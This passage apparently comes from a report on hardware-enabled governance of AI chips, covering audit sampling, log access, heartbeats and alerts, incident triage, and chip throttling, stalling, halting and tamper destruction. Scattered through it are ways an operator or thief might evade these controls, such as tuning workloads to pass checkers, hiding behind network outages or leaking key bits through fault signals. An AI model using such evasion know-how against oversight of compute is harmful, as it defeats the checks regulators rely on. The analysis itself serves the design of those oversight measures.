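A single random check has a 99% chance of missing the bad intervals. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss them is

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049,

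so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The result depends on the share of bad intervals and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. With 100,000 chips, 300 checks would work just as well, provided that 1% of the intervals were still bad. Smaller violations need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

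This calculation assumes that a check always recognises a bad interval. If it recognises only half of them, the auditor's chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%. A check that wrongly flags 1% of good intervals would also give an entirely honest operator about three false alarms a month.

Sampling works well for long training runs but poorly for brief events. If stealing the weights took only one hour on one chip, checking 300 of 720,000 chip-hours would have a 0.04% chance of including that hour. A tamper sensor's event record is much more useful for that kind of breach.

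The operator must not know which intervals the auditor will choose until the hashes are fixed, and has to keep the data until then. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would generate at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The auditor would need to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both data volumes assume that every token travels in its own bulky message, and more efficient packing could make them many times smaller.

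### Who may read the log?

The sensitivity of the data is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of storing them. Petrie and Aarne suggest three rules for access to detailed logs:

| Rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open to auditors | Auditors can find violations that no automatic check has caught | Exposes the most information and takes up the most expert time |
| Kept locally until an incident, like the black box on an aeroplane | Most data never leave the operator | If nobody notices a violation, nobody opens the log |
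| Released after a set delay | Trade secrets have lost some of their value by then | Enforcement may come too late |

A year's delay may be long enough for a developer's training method to stop being sensitive, but it does little to protect the customers, because information such as a patient's medical history remains just as private.

For the leased cluster, it is probably best to send event records to the licensor and keep the workload log locally until an incident. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, or the licensor could call any failed check one and read everything. The definition should include failed random audits, so that access does not depend entirely on the chip detecting its own misuse. The licensor should hold hashes of the workload log, so that the operator cannot rewrite it undetected once an investigation begins.

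Even event records should have some protection. Meter readings from 1,000 chips show how busy the cluster is, and a rival could use them to guess when a large training run started.

If somebody has to read the detailed log, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the auditor's representative could study it in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and take away only what they remember. An expert may remember quite a lot, though, and Petrie and colleagues also suggest that an AI agent might eventually read the log instead and report only its conclusion.

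### The privacy objection

Companies and the public have good reason to distrust hardware that reports on its users. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt calls while letting government agencies listen once they had established legal authority. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy objections and partly because of technical weaknesses. They also warn that leaks from AI chips could make developers race harder, either because they learn of a rival's progress or because they fear losing their own lead.

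They recommend collecting only specified data, showing them to as few people as necessary and ideally requiring the consent of the chip's owner or operator. Refusing consent must have consequences, however, because otherwise a guilty operator would refuse. The licensor could make cooperation with audits a condition of renewal. An operator could then still keep the data private, but its licence would not be renewed.

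Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce how much sensitive data is stored. The operator could encrypt the data, hold them in the customer's own country, and delete them after a few days unless there was a discrepancy. Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request. The auditor could also select hashes early, so that the operator stored only the corresponding data. That would help companies that promise some customers not to retain their data, although they still could not keep the promise in full. But an operator who learns of the selection while the work is still running might change the work to suit it.

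Local automated checks would go further, because the guarantee processor would report only whether the workload had passed or failed. Petrie and Aarne think this is likely to work for properties that hardware can measure directly, such as clock cycles, power use and the number of chips involved. The checker would have to infer the purpose of the work from typical patterns, and it could fail permitted workloads or pass forbidden ones. They suggest that a language model running locally might do this better, but researchers still need to assemble examples of permitted and forbidden workloads and test the checkers on them before anyone can give a reliable error rate.

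If such a check wrongly fails a developer, the obvious way to prove innocence is to reveal the workload, which the developer may want to keep private. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer could instead build a small, harmless example that triggers the same mistake. This would show that the checker can be wrong, but not that the original workload was permitted.

A dishonest developer could keep altering a forbidden workload until it passed the checker. Petrie and Aarne suggest making this harder by keeping the checker's rules secret, but a state could probably discover them, and secrecy would be unacceptable in an agreement that requires all parties to have access to inspect the system. They also suggest updating the checker from time to time and running it again on old logs, so that a developer who cheats successfully today might still be caught later. This works only if the operator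 still has the logs, and Baker and colleagues propose deleting most of the data within days. Keeping the hashes for longer would not solve the problem, because the updated checker needs the original data.

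## Who should be alerted, and how?

A log is useful only if someone knows to read it, so someone outside the chip also has to find out when a check fails. The chip can send a signed alert when this happens, or it can send a signed "all OK" message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the licensor can treat a missing heartbeat as the warning.

### Alerts and heartbeats

An alert carries more information because it can include the whole event record. The licensor could learn within seconds that two meters on chip 0417 give different readings. But the alert arrives only if the chip still works, the network is up and nobody blocks the message. A thief can cut the cable before opening the enclosure, and an operator can filter outgoing traffic. A licensor who relies on alerts alone can't tell whether a silent chip has been stolen or just has nothing to report.

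With heartbeats, cutting the cable or destroying the chip sets off the alarm. To hide a violation, the operator has to keep valid heartbeats coming. The chip signs each heartbeat so the operator can't make one up, and each should also include a random number that the licensor has just sent, so the operator can't replay an old one. An attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key can still forge heartbeats.

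The two methods work best together. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), an industry standard that lets hardware components authenticate each other, supports both. In a session that uses heartbeats, each side ends the session after two successive periods without traffic, but the device keeps running. A device can also send notices of events, numbered from zero, so a recipient who gets number 6 and then number 8 knows that one is missing. The numbering does not reveal the loss of the most recent notice, but a licensed chip could do so by putting the number of its latest event in every heartbeat.

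An expiring licence is already a slow heartbeat, especially if renewal depends on evidence of compliant use, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Petrie and colleagues also describe the reverse arrangement, in which the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update, for example every three months. Both give the operator a reason to stay in contact, but they are too slow to catch a theft in progress, because a chip with a full example licence could run for 6.8 days before anyone noticed.

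### How often heartbeats go missing

Shorter intervals bring more false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 chips each report every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and the network loses 0.1% of the messages. The licensor would expect

100,000 × 144 × 0.001 = 14,400 missing heartbeats a day,

even if every chip is working lawfully. Nobody could investigate them all. The usual solution is to wait for several misses in a row from the same chip. If losses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001<sup>3</sup>, or one in a billion, and 14.4 million messages a day would produce such a run about once in 70 days.

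| Misses in a row before an alarm | Expected false alarms | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,400 a day | 10 minutes |
| 2 | About 14 a day | 20 minutes |
| 3 | About one in 70 days | 30 minutes |
| 4 | About one in 190 years | 40 minutes |

The delay is longest when a chip goes silent just after reporting. Half an hour may be acceptable for a stolen chip, which is useless to the thief until it runs somewhere else, but it is a long time if someone is copying the weights.

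Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, measured the same trade-off on real networks. They used four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium to compare 13 programs that detect crashed computers from missing "heartbeat" messages. With 100 heartbeats a second, allowing two seconds to detect a crash instead of 0.2 seconds cut the lowest achievable rate of false suspicions by about 99%. No length of wait could confirm a crash, because a crashed machine and a very slow one look identical from outside.

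### Why failures come in groups

The figure of one false alarm in 70 days is far too optimistic, because network losses are not independent. In one of Wang and colleagues' day-long recordings, a healthy machine that should have sent a heartbeat every 10 milliseconds went unheard for 219.7 seconds, or about 22,000 missed heartbeats in a row. If losses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, even ten misses in a row would almost never happen.

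Chips also share cables, switches and power supplies. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of a switch at the top of a server rack, whose failure makes every machine in the rack unreachable at once. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites reports that network links in large production AI clusters drop out and come back 5,000 to 60,000 times a day. Most of these dropouts are probably too short to interrupt three heartbeats ten minutes apart, but some faults take longer to clear. For one class of packet losses, including those between switches, the paper cites an average of 161 minutes just to locate the fault.

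Suppose the leased cluster of 1,000 chips loses its outside connection for 40 minutes once a year. Every chip misses at least three heartbeats, so the licensor gets 1,000 false alarms from each outage. The calculation that assumes independent losses gives one false alarm in about 19 years.

The licensor can reduce the number of alerts by grouping alarms from chips that share a switch or a cable. *The Computer System Trail* describes a rule for storage systems that groups failures into one burst if each occurs within 120 seconds of the last. Chips that report every ten minutes at different times would need a wider window, since the alarms from a single outage would be spread over ten minutes.

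Grouping could let a thief wait for an outage, or cause one, and remove a chip while everyone blames the network. The licensor should keep the alarm open for each chip until that chip sends a fresh heartbeat and its log for the missing period. If 999 of 1,000 chips come back, someone should still visit the site to check on the last one.

Sending repeated probes before raising an alarm also helps. One of the programs that Wang and colleagues tested sends several probes, stops at the first reply and suspects a crash only if they all fail. At the faster message rate and with half a second to decide, it wrongly suspected a crash over 80% less often than the next best program, although it ran live while most of the others used recordings. Repeated probes do little to prevent false alarms during a long network outage unless some of them travel by a separate network.

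Nuclear inspectors have faced the same uncertainty on a larger scale. On 30 May 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost the data feed from its monitoring equipment at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied in March. Modern Power Systems reported that the technical interruption lasted almost two weeks. After the data returned, the agency's director general insisted that inspectors still had to go to the plant as soon as possible, because they could not verify the nuclear material remotely. A missing heartbeat from an AI chip would likewise show only that contact had been lost, and somebody might have to go to the data centre to find out why.

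### Who should be told first?

The operator is often best placed to find out what happened, because they can inspect the rack in person, but they may also have something to hide.

| Party | Why tell it early | Why be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can inspect the chip and network within minutes | May be responsible for the violation |
| Custodian | Answers for the chips or the model and can protect them | May lose income or reputation if the violation becomes known |
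| Manufacturer | Can recognise a fault that affects other customers too | May be reluctant to admit a defect |
| Licensor | Knows whether it refused a renewal, and decides on the next one | May learn more about the operator's business than it needs to |
| Regulator | Can compel answers and impose penalties | May have too few staff to sort through false alarms |

For an expired licence or a slow location check, the alert should probably go to the operator and the custodian at the same time. Most of these cases will be caused by lost emails and network faults, which the operator can fix. The licensor may receive the event record automatically, but it can give the operator time to respond before treating the event as a suspected breach. The report to the regulator can usually wait until someone has confirmed the problem, unless a law such as the Chip Security Act requires it earlier.

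Some warnings can go out before any check fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud providers to count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A licensed chip could use its meter to send similar warnings. A warning when 20% of the example licence remained would give the operator about 33 hours to arrange a renewal.

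Alerts about physical tampering, inconsistent meters and forbidden workloads should go directly to the custodian and the licensor, because the operator is an obvious suspect. Early notice would give a guilty operator time to remove evidence or prepare an excuse. In the leased cluster, the operator's customers and the developer whose model is at risk may also depend on someone other than the operator finding out.

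It is hard to send an alert without the operator noticing when the operator runs the network. Encryption hides the contents, but if a chip normally sends a heartbeat every ten minutes, an unexpected message would still reveal the alert. The chip could put the alert inside its next heartbeat and encrypt all heartbeats to the same length. The operator could then block the alert only by blocking the heartbeat, which would cause an alarm anyway. This would delay the alert by up to ten minutes, and an honest operator may object to a chip that sends out messages nobody on site can read. As a compromise, the messages could use a short, fixed format, and the chip could release the key to old heartbeats after a month so that the operator can check what they contained.

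### From alert to incident

Ordinary cybersecurity procedures for sorting alerts carry over reasonably well to licence violations. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes adverse events from incidents. An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, including a power failure. It becomes an incident only when someone has analysed it, taken known false positives into account and found that it meets criteria set beforehand. A violation signal is an adverse event in this sense, and calling it a breach as soon as it arrives would skip that analysis.

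The first step is triage, a quick review to confirm that something has happened and estimate how serious and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise prioritising incidents by factors such as the importance of the equipment, the effect on data and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than by order of arrival. Suppose that 300 leased chips lose contact at 14:00 after a switch fails, and at 14:05 a tamper sensor trips on one chip holding the developer's weights. The single chip should come first because leaked weights cannot be made secret again, while the other 300 chips will probably reconnect once someone replaces the switch.

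The guidance also distinguishes escalation (giving a case more people or time) from elevation (involving more senior managers). A puzzling meter fault may need escalation to a hardware specialist, while shutting down a whole service may need elevation to someone with the authority to decide. Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and who must be told what and when.

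Their guidance fits less well when the operator is the suspect. It is written for organisations defending themselves, and it requires management approval for reports to regulators and law enforcement. If the operator's managers ordered the forbidden training run, they could block any report of it. The guidance does warn that outside service providers may be compromised or have malicious insiders. A licence agreement would have to apply the same suspicion to the operator, and give the custodian or licensor the right to open a case without the operator's consent.

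### Error or evasion?

Triage can confirm that a check failed without establishing why, which is known as the attribution problem. Suppose an auditor reruns part of the leased cluster's work and gets a different hash from the one in the log. The operator may have run a different model and lied about it, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual but permitted job. The auditor can't tell which from the hashes, because one flipped bit changes a hash as completely as a different model would.

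If the licensor accepts "malfunction" as an excuse, a dishonest operator can practise on spare chips until the cheating looks like a common fault. But if the licensor treats every mismatch as cheating, honest operators will face repeated accusations, which the agreement may not survive.

Testing the system before it goes into service would help the parties learn which false alarms are typical and how often they occur. Suppose tests show one innocent mismatch in 10,000 checks. An auditor who makes 3,000 checks should expect 0.3 innocent mismatches on average. If faults are independent, five or more would occur by chance in only about one in 60,000 such audits. Finding that many would rule out stray bit flips fairly convincingly, but it would not prove evasion, because a software bug can cause the same mismatch repeatedly.

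The proposed remedy is for the operator and the licensor to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The details remain open, partly because what counts as an investigation is a political question. For the leased cluster, the steps might be:

1. The licensor compares the event record with known faults in that chip and firmware version.
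2. The parties repeat the check on separate hardware, with checking software from a different supplier. If the mismatch disappears, the first checker was probably at fault.
3. The operator supplies maintenance and network records for the period.
4. The operator puts the data behind the hash into a secure facility, which examines them and releases only a result. If the parties dispute that result, the facility can release hashes of the offending data.
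5. Inspectors visit the site, examine the chip and, if necessary, read the data in a controlled room.

An honest operator with a faulty sensor would probably finish at step 1 or 3 and reveal almost nothing. A guilty operator would have to keep its story consistent with more evidence at each step. Each step needs a deadline, and the agreement must specify how a refusal will be treated, or the operator could stall at step 3 indefinitely.

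The hardest cases are those with too little evidence to determine what happened, for example because a chip has burnt out or its stored data is unreadable. The parties could agree to record such a case as an error but count it against the operator, so that a second or third unexplained loss leads directly to an inspection. This would sometimes be unfair to an unlucky operator, but without such a rule anyone could escape a finding by destroying a chip.

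### Secrets in the alarms

Alarms can also leak the data that the secure facility is supposed to protect. The licensor's checking software may read confidential data there but may report only "pass" or "fault". A dishonest licensor could write the software to report a fault whenever a chosen bit of the operator's data is 1. Each check would then reveal one bit, so 256 checks would reveal a 256-bit encryption key. This is too slow to steal a model's weights, which run to trillions of bits, but a thief may need only the key.

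About half of those 256 checks would report faults, which the operator would surely notice. The proposed defence is therefore an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the parties suspect deliberate signalling. The limit has to be tight. If it allows five faults in 1,000 checks, the software can leak roughly 43 bits by choosing which checks to fail, because there are about 8.3 trillion ways to place up to five faults among them. At that rate, leaking the key would take about 6,000 checks.

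If the facility told the licensor only the total number of faults in each 1,000 checks, from zero to five, the leak would fall below three bits per batch. The licensor would learn of faults later, and any investigation would have to begin inside the facility, where the parties can see which check failed.

A guilty operator could also abuse the budget if the licensor had to stop checking once faults reached the limit. The operator could use up the budget with harmless errors and then start the forbidden work. If faults exceed the budget, both the operator's hardware and the licensor's software should therefore be examined while the checks continue.

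## How can hardware slow, stall or disable a workload?

The licensor may not want the suspect work to continue at full speed during an investigation, which can take days or weeks. Engineers have simulated throttling in some detail, but stalling, halting and permanent disablement exist mostly as published designs.

### Slowing the chip down

Lowering a GPU's clock frequency or switching off some of its cores slows almost every program that runs on it. A team at Princeton University looked for a more selective method in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and restricted the supply of data to its cores.

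Each group of cores has a small, fast store called shared memory. All the cores also use the L2 cache, a larger store that keeps copies of recently used data so that the chip uses its slower main memory less often. The team compared ten possible restrictions and chose four: shrinking the cache, delaying its responses, making it respond less often, and reducing how many parts of shared memory can be accessed at once.

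The effect depends on what a language model is doing. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each piece of data for many tokens, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every fetch. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip does so little arithmetic per fetch that it spends much of its time waiting for memory. These were the results for one typical calculation from each phase, with each restriction at its most severe:

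| Restriction | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
| Cache responses at one-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

A chip that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long to do the same work. Shrinking the cache slows prefill because the cores reuse the same data and have to fetch it again from main memory. Decode reuses little data, so it slows down very little. A longer delay slows decode but barely affects prefill, because during prefill the chip has plenty of other work to do while it waits.

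To slow a whole chatbot service, the licensor would therefore need at least two restrictions. Services often process prompts and answers in the same batch. In tests with different numbers of tokens per batch, the delay worked best on small batches and the other three restrictions worked best on large ones, with the crossover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. Two restrictions together usually slow the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, because one bottleneck hides the other. However, shrinking the cache while slowing main memory slows prefill more than expected.

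All four restrictions switch on within one clock cycle, though the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. In prefill it took about 5,000 cycles after the cut to shared memory and 5,000 to 7,000 after the cut in cache responses. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed part remain usable until new data replace them. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, that is

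80,000 ÷ (1.41 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 57 microseconds.

The paper gives this as about 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long. Even 50 milliseconds would be fast enough to respond to a licence violation, and checking the signature on a throttling order would probably take longer than carrying it out.

The four mechanisms need little extra circuitry. The largest adds about 10,700 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each, and the shared-memory restriction adds none. The designs also adapt techniques that chipmakers already use for other purposes, such as reserving parts of a cache for important programs.

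The team also ran six other GPU programs, from graphics to scientific computing. The restrictions slowed them far less than the language model, except for one physics simulation that also depended heavily on shared memory. A university sharing the leased cluster could therefore keep running its simulations at close to normal speed while the licensor investigated a language model on the same chips. Switching off cores, however, slowed nearly all the programs.

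All of these slowdowns come from a simulator, and the team had no physical chip with the new circuits. For the longest calculations, they simulated the first two billion instructions and scaled up the result. They estimated the effect on three complete models by adding the runtimes of five main steps, which leaves out smaller operations and interactions between the steps. They expect the same trends on newer GPUs, but the exact figures and the ranking of the restrictions could change.

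The simulations also covered only inference, so the effect on training still needs to be tested. Training relies on large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so shrinking the cache might slow training a great deal while barely slowing decode. That would suit a licence that permits serving a model but forbids training one, although it would also slow prompt processing.

An operator could get around a throttle by using more chips, since five chips at one-fifth speed do roughly the work of one at full speed. Switching to a smaller model would also restore some speed. The Princeton team welcomes that switch because they want to make a dangerous AI less capable, but it would be much less useful to a licensor enforcing a ban on a particular customer.

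Whoever controls the network can also block an order to throttle that comes from outside the chip. Throttling when a licence expires avoids this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which a GPU would fall to 1% of its performance at that point, so an hour's work would take 100 hours. This would practically halt a live chatbot, but an unfinished computation would stay in memory and continue slowly until the operator renewed the licence.

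Hardware can also slow the links between chips. The same survey discusses an idea from a US government request for comment to limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 GB a second. Petrie and Aarne put the fastest links between H100 chips at 900 GB a second, so the limit would sharply slow a training run spread over several groups, but would not slow one whose model fitted inside a single group. Slow links are also a weaker obstacle than they once were, because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

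### Holding the work in memory

Even a severe throttle lets the suspect work continue. To stop the work without losing it, the hardware can cut off the accelerator's data while keeping its memory powered. Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a component through which data enter and leave the accelerator. They prefer to use a modified network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the data-centre network. A third party could fit one to existing servers, and Amazon already uses its own network cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart.

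Petrie and Aarne describe the necessary controls as part of a scheme for counting the operations that went into a model. Before a chip sends out its results, the interlock declares how many operations they took, plus a margin for any the chip performs while the data are leaving. If the chip exceeds the margin, the interlock stops the output. It can also hold back incoming data until the output has finished. A licence check could use the same controls to stall a job:

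1. A check fails, and the interlock stops passing data in both directions.
2. The accelerator finishes the operations for which it already has data and instructions, then waits.
3. The memory stays powered, so the weights, gradients and cached context remain in place.
4. The licensor signs a release or a new licence.
5. The interlock lets data through again, and the job continues from where it stopped.

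During a stall, the interlock would have to signal the senders to wait, and their software would have to support this. The interlock could not store all the data that arrived, because a fast network controller carries 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second, and one minute of traffic at full speed would fill 6 TB.

A network controller also misses traffic that stays within a rack. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over links separate from the outside network. If the interlock sat only on the outside network, those GPUs could keep working on data they already had, though they could not send out the results. A chatbot would soon run out of prompts, but a training run with its data on local drives might continue for hours.

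Moving the interlock closer to the accelerator would close this gap, but it would then have to handle much more data. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of the computing power needed just to encrypt each kind of traffic on an H100:

| Traffic that the interlock encrypts | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 GB a second | About 0.5% |
| Between neighbouring GPUs | 900 GB a second | About 3% |
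| Between the processor and its main memory | 3,000 GB a second | About 11% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this burden, but the interlock might also add delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* leaves open the engineering question of how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

A stall on one chip can quickly halt the rest of a distributed job. During training, the chips regularly combine their results before moving on, so all of them wait for the slowest. If one of the 1,000 leased chips stalls, the other 999 will probably be idle within seconds. Communication software usually ends the whole job if a chip doesn't respond within a set time. The stalled chip's memory would still be intact, but the operator would have to restart from the last saved copy. To avoid that, the stall has to be shorter than the time limit,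 or the interlocks have to warn the software first and then pause the entire job together.

Large training runs already cope with frequent interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. An occasional extra interruption from a licence check would make little difference if the operator could replace the stalled chip. The network's layout affects how easy this is. In an NVL72 rack, every GPU connects to central switches, so the others can work around a missing one fairly easily. Google's TPU chips are connected in a grid and pass data from neighbour to neighbour, so a single dead chip disrupts the routes.

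A stall is usually less disruptive when the chips are serving a model. If one server stalls, others can take over its new requests, although customers in the middle of a conversation may have to wait or start again.

### Halting when permission runs out

Petrie's firmware licence halts a chip when its allowance of clock cycles reaches zero. It relies on a single mechanism, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable it or find a way to use the chip that avoids the check. His later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of the chip's ordinary logic, such as a circuit that adds numbers or one that sends packets of data left or right according to their address.

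Each security block has its own random-number generator, signature checker and counter. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on, so the block has to obtain permission before anything works:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the operator sends them to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs a licence for each nonce and returns it.
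4. The block checks the signature and confirms that the licence matches its current nonce.
5. If both are correct, the block adds the allowance to its counter and enables the logic it controls.
6. The counter falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block disables its logic until it receives a new licence.

The nonce prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, they would use 3.65 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any of the earlier ones is about one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

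The blocks would take up very little space. The signature checker accounts for most of the 40,000 transistors in each one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of them. The physical layout would be harder than this figure suggests, because designers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded chip without delaying its signals.

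An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them, whereas a conventional lock can be defeated through a single weakness. Pulses of voltage or laser light can sometimes make a circuit skip a security check, but here they would have to succeed in thousands of separate places. The most common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the features on a modern AI chip.

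The same redundancy creates a risk for honest operators, because a single block that fails in the wrong way could make the whole chip unreliable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure in a year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance, and the leased cluster would lose about ten chips a year. Chipmakers manage similar risks in other repeated circuits, but the blocks would have to be extremely reliable.

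### Hidden chips and power cuts

A thief can block an "off" command by moving a chip to a shielded room with no internet connection, but this also blocks the new licences the chip needs to keep running. Engineers call this licence requirement a deadman's switch, after the controls that stop a train when the driver lets go. Even if the licensor learns of the theft at once, the chip runs until it has used up its allowance.

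Anyone who controls the electricity supply to a known data centre can act much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Inspectors could then check that the chips stayed off. Cutting power needs no special circuits, but it also wipes the chips' working memory and stops lawful jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing through firmware.

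Power cuts are a particular problem for the embedded design because they reset every counter to zero. An accidental power cut would leave the leased cluster idle until the licensor had answered requests from all 1,000 chips. The operator could not keep spare licences, because the blocks would generate new nonces when they restarted. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links. Longer licences would help during a network failure but not after a restart.

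One variant of the design seems to avoid this problem. The block would form its nonce from its ID and a count of the licences it has used, and would store the count in write-once memory. The licensor could then predict the next few nonces and issue some licences in advance. About 2,000 bits per block would be enough for daily licences over five years. But writing these bits takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

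The random version's requests total about 10 kB per chip, or 10 MB for the leased cluster. A file that small is easy to send, but the managers of a data centre with no outside connection may worry that other data could leave in it.

The embedded design is detailed but untested in silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. The firmware version could arrive sooner. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

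### Forfeiting the allowance

Petrie's penalty for inconsistent meter readings, the loss of the remaining allowance, limits how often an attacker can adjust the wiring and try again.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of making the false readings agree, the attacker should expect about 49 failures before the first success. With no penalty for failure, the attacker could just keep trying. If each failure used up a full example licence of 6.8 days, the 49 failures would use up 333 days of permitted work, and the licensor would notice the stream of early renewal requests. A thief who could not get renewals would have only one attempt.

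Spare licences weaken this defence. If the chip stores ten, an attacker presumably gets ten more attempts. The licensor could limit the number of spares or make the chip reject all of them after an inconsistent reading. Either measure would be harder on an honest operator with a faulty sensor.

A gentler alternative would be to stall the chip until the licensor signed a release. An attacker still could not adjust the wires indefinitely, because the licensor would have to approve a release after each failure. An honest operator would keep the allowance and the unfinished work. However, the model's weights would remain in the memory of a chip that someone may be tampering with.

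The embedded design could apply a similar penalty inside each block. A detector would reset the counter if it sensed a sudden voltage change of the kind used to disrupt circuits. A power supply fault might trigger it too, so the licensor would need to know how often that happens before treating a reset as evidence of an attack.

### Disabling the chip permanently

A halt works only while the mechanism that enforces it is intact, and a government that openly abandoned an agreement could put thousands of engineers to work on removing that mechanism from its chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that any attempt to open the secure enclosure should permanently disable the accelerator. The tamper response has to finish before the attacker can disconnect it, and a battery has to keep the sensors working when the power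 is off.

Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to destroy a chip's ability to compute. The easiest to add to existing hardware is overvoltage, which needs no change to the chip's silicon. Capacitors near the chip would charge during normal operation. If a sensor detected tampering, they would apply more voltage than the chip's circuits can withstand.

Antifuses would have to be built into a new chip. An antifuse permanently makes a connection, unlike an ordinary fuse, which breaks one. The manufacturer would scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and design it to work only while they remained in the right pattern. A tamper signal would change so many of them that the chip could never work again.

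The most experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material on the chip that would produce intense local heat when triggered. This would create a fire hazard in a building full of expensive equipment, and engineers would have to show that the material would stay safe for years next to a hot processor.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reports eight trials of small explosive charges on GPUs. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker concluded that the method is reliable when the charge is in the right place. Eight trials with different arrangements are too few to establish that, and they did not test whether a tamper sensor would trigger the charge correctly.

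Explosives would probably be too hazardous for most data centres anyway. Companies might need permits to store and transport the equipment, trained staff to install and service it, and a safe way to dispose of it. The same talk lists, as future work, containment that would allow ordinary handling. Until such containment exists, a false alarm could injure a technician as well as ruin a chip.

Petrie and Aarne also discuss a way to disable a chip without physically damaging it. The enclosure's electrical properties would supply the key that decrypts the chip's firmware. Opening the enclosure would change those properties and destroy the key, leaving the chip without the software it needs. But an attacker who obtained one working copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, could revive every chip of that type. Deriving the key may also take seconds, while some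 attacks require a response within about a millisecond, so the enclosure would still need active sensors.

The larger the enclosure, the more hardware a false alarm can destroy. Petrie and Aarne note that enclosing a whole rack would be quicker to design than enclosing each chip, because it requires less integration with the accelerator. But if the tamper response disabled everything inside, one faulty sensor on an NVL72 rack could destroy 72 GPUs. An enclosure with more chips would also have more breakdowns, and technicians would need an authorised way to open it for repairs without triggering the tamper response.

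### The responses compared

| Response | Speed | Can it be reversed? | Hardware needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle through cache or shared memory | One cycle to switch; prefill settles in about 4 to 57 microseconds | Yes | Small additions to a new chip | Detailed simulation of one GPU model |
| Stall on the data path | Probably fast, but the chip first finishes work it already has data for | Yes, if the job has not timed out | Modified network controller, or an interlock closer to the chip | Published design; similar network cards already isolate cloud customers |
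| Halt through firmware | When the allowance runs out; up to 6.8 days with the example licence | A new licence restarts the chip, but unsaved work may be lost | Firmware update on chips with suitable security features | Published design |
| Halt through embedded blocks | When the allowance runs out, or at once if the chip loses power | As with firmware | New chip with thousands of security blocks | Published circuit design; no working prototype |
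| Forfeiture of the allowance | Soon after a failed comparison | A new licence restarts the chip, but the old allowance is gone | At least two independent meters | Brief proposal |
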